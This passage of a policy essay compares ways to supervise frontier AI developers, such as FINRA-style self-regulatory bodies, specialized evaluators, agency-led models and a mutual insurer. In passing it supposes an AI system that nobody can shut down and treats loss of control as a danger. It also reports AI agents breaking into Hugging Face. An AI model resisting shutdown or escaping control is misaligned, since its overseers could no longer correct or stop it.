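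Repayment is the weakest of the six methods. FINRA could order Robinhood to repay customers because the firm had a record of every account. A hospital hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used, and it has no account with the developer. Hugging Face knew whose agents had broken in, but even it was not a customer with a claim under a contract. Repayment would do little for the victims of a biological attack or of an AI system that nobody can shut down.

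Expulsion could keep a closed model off the American market if a law made membership a condition of release. It would not affect weights that people had already downloaded, and an expelled company could go on using its own model internally. SROs also hesitate to use their harshest tools. FINRA, for example, can label a brokerage firm "restricted" to warn off investors. Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, that found FINRA applied the label to no firm in the first year, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. An AI body with three founders would probably hesitate more, because expelling one could cost it a third of its income.

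Having few members would help in other ways. Examiners could know each company well, and members would notice quickly if a rival stopped testing. But the body would lack statistics like the daily losses the NFA used to check swap dealers' models. A dozen developers releasing a few models a year would generate very little evidence about which test results precede a disaster, and waiting for more would defeat the purpose of preventing one.

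Some of the harm cannot be repaid, and this matters most for the design because it pushes supervision towards approval before release. The experience of FINRA's crypto applicants shows how badly newcomers can be treated under prior approval, so an AI body would also need strict deadlines for its own decisions and enough staff to meet them.

### Other ways to organize supervision

Thomas argues for one body that keeps widening its membership because somebody must be able to see the whole industry. The founders would have less power to shape that body for themselves if the agency controlled the membership threshold and most of the board were independent. The NFA is his best precedent, since it took in both currency dealers and swap dealers and wrote workable rules for them. FINRA's record with crypto firms is less encouraging. Thomas's own design also gives foreign developers no votes and puts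 the deployers of open-weight models under the agency instead of the SRO. A wider membership would mostly help with biology start-ups, internal models and perhaps agent builders.

Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, argues for several specialized bodies, partly because no single institution can be expert in everything. Competing evaluators could also expose lax audits by checking one another's work, and a model with a single use would not have to meet irrelevant standards. This would suit a company that makes biology models, much as the short rulebook suited crowdfunding portals. It would work less well for agents, because a general-purpose agent could fall outside every specialized body's jurisdiction, particularly if the danger were loss of control, much as Robinhood's crypto business fell outside that of both FINRA and the NFA.

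Another option is to have a public agency regulate and give an industry body only technical work, such as designing tests and accrediting auditors. Private companies would then not judge their competitors, and the agency could act against a founder without depending on the founder's money. The best evidence for this option comes from Japan, where more of the crypto association's general rules are becoming law. But it works only if the agency is able and willing to act. While the SEC hesitated over crypto custody and app design, an industry body with no powers of its own could not have acted on either.

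A mutual insurer, owned by its members, would rely on financial incentives instead. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, so nobody learns what went wrong. Their insurer would set standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Each member would have a reason to care about the others' safety because it would help pay for their failures. FINRA's members have much less at stake in one another's conduct. The nearest financial example is the clearinghouse that raised its demands on Robinhood in a single morning during the GameStop episode, much faster than any SRO has moved.

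An AI insurer would have to guess the cost of disasters that have never happened, whereas the clearinghouse could set its price from that day's trading. The insurer would also have too few members to spread the risk. If three companies split a $9 billion loss equally, each would pay $3 billion, and a loss many times larger could bankrupt the insurer. Open-weight and foreign developers would have little reason to join unless their customers or the law required insurance.

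Critics also charge that the founders will write rules that mainly burden their rivals. 李 reports fears that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and give open-source developers little part in writing its standards. The argument is strongest when it doesn't assume bad faith. People who have always run closed models will naturally see monitoring and withdrawal as basic safety, and a rule that requires both without exception would in practice ban open weights. Anthropic's criticism of GLM-5.3 shows the difficulty, because Anthropic is a competitor that sells models with the safeguards it recommended.

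The criticism may still be right. The Next Web reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and found that it refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model when it came out, though it was well behind the best closed American models. In finance, the NFA's capital minimum for currency dealers likewise favored large firms and was still justified.

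The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that AI companies' money pay for shared testing tools, not for writing safety standards. That would remove one source of bias, but the founders' staff would still know the most about testing and would probably shape the standards. A better sign of good faith would be strict rules for the founders' own unfamiliar business, the models they use internally. The Future of Life Institute has already urged OpenAI to assess the risks of those models before staff use them widely, instead of afterwards.
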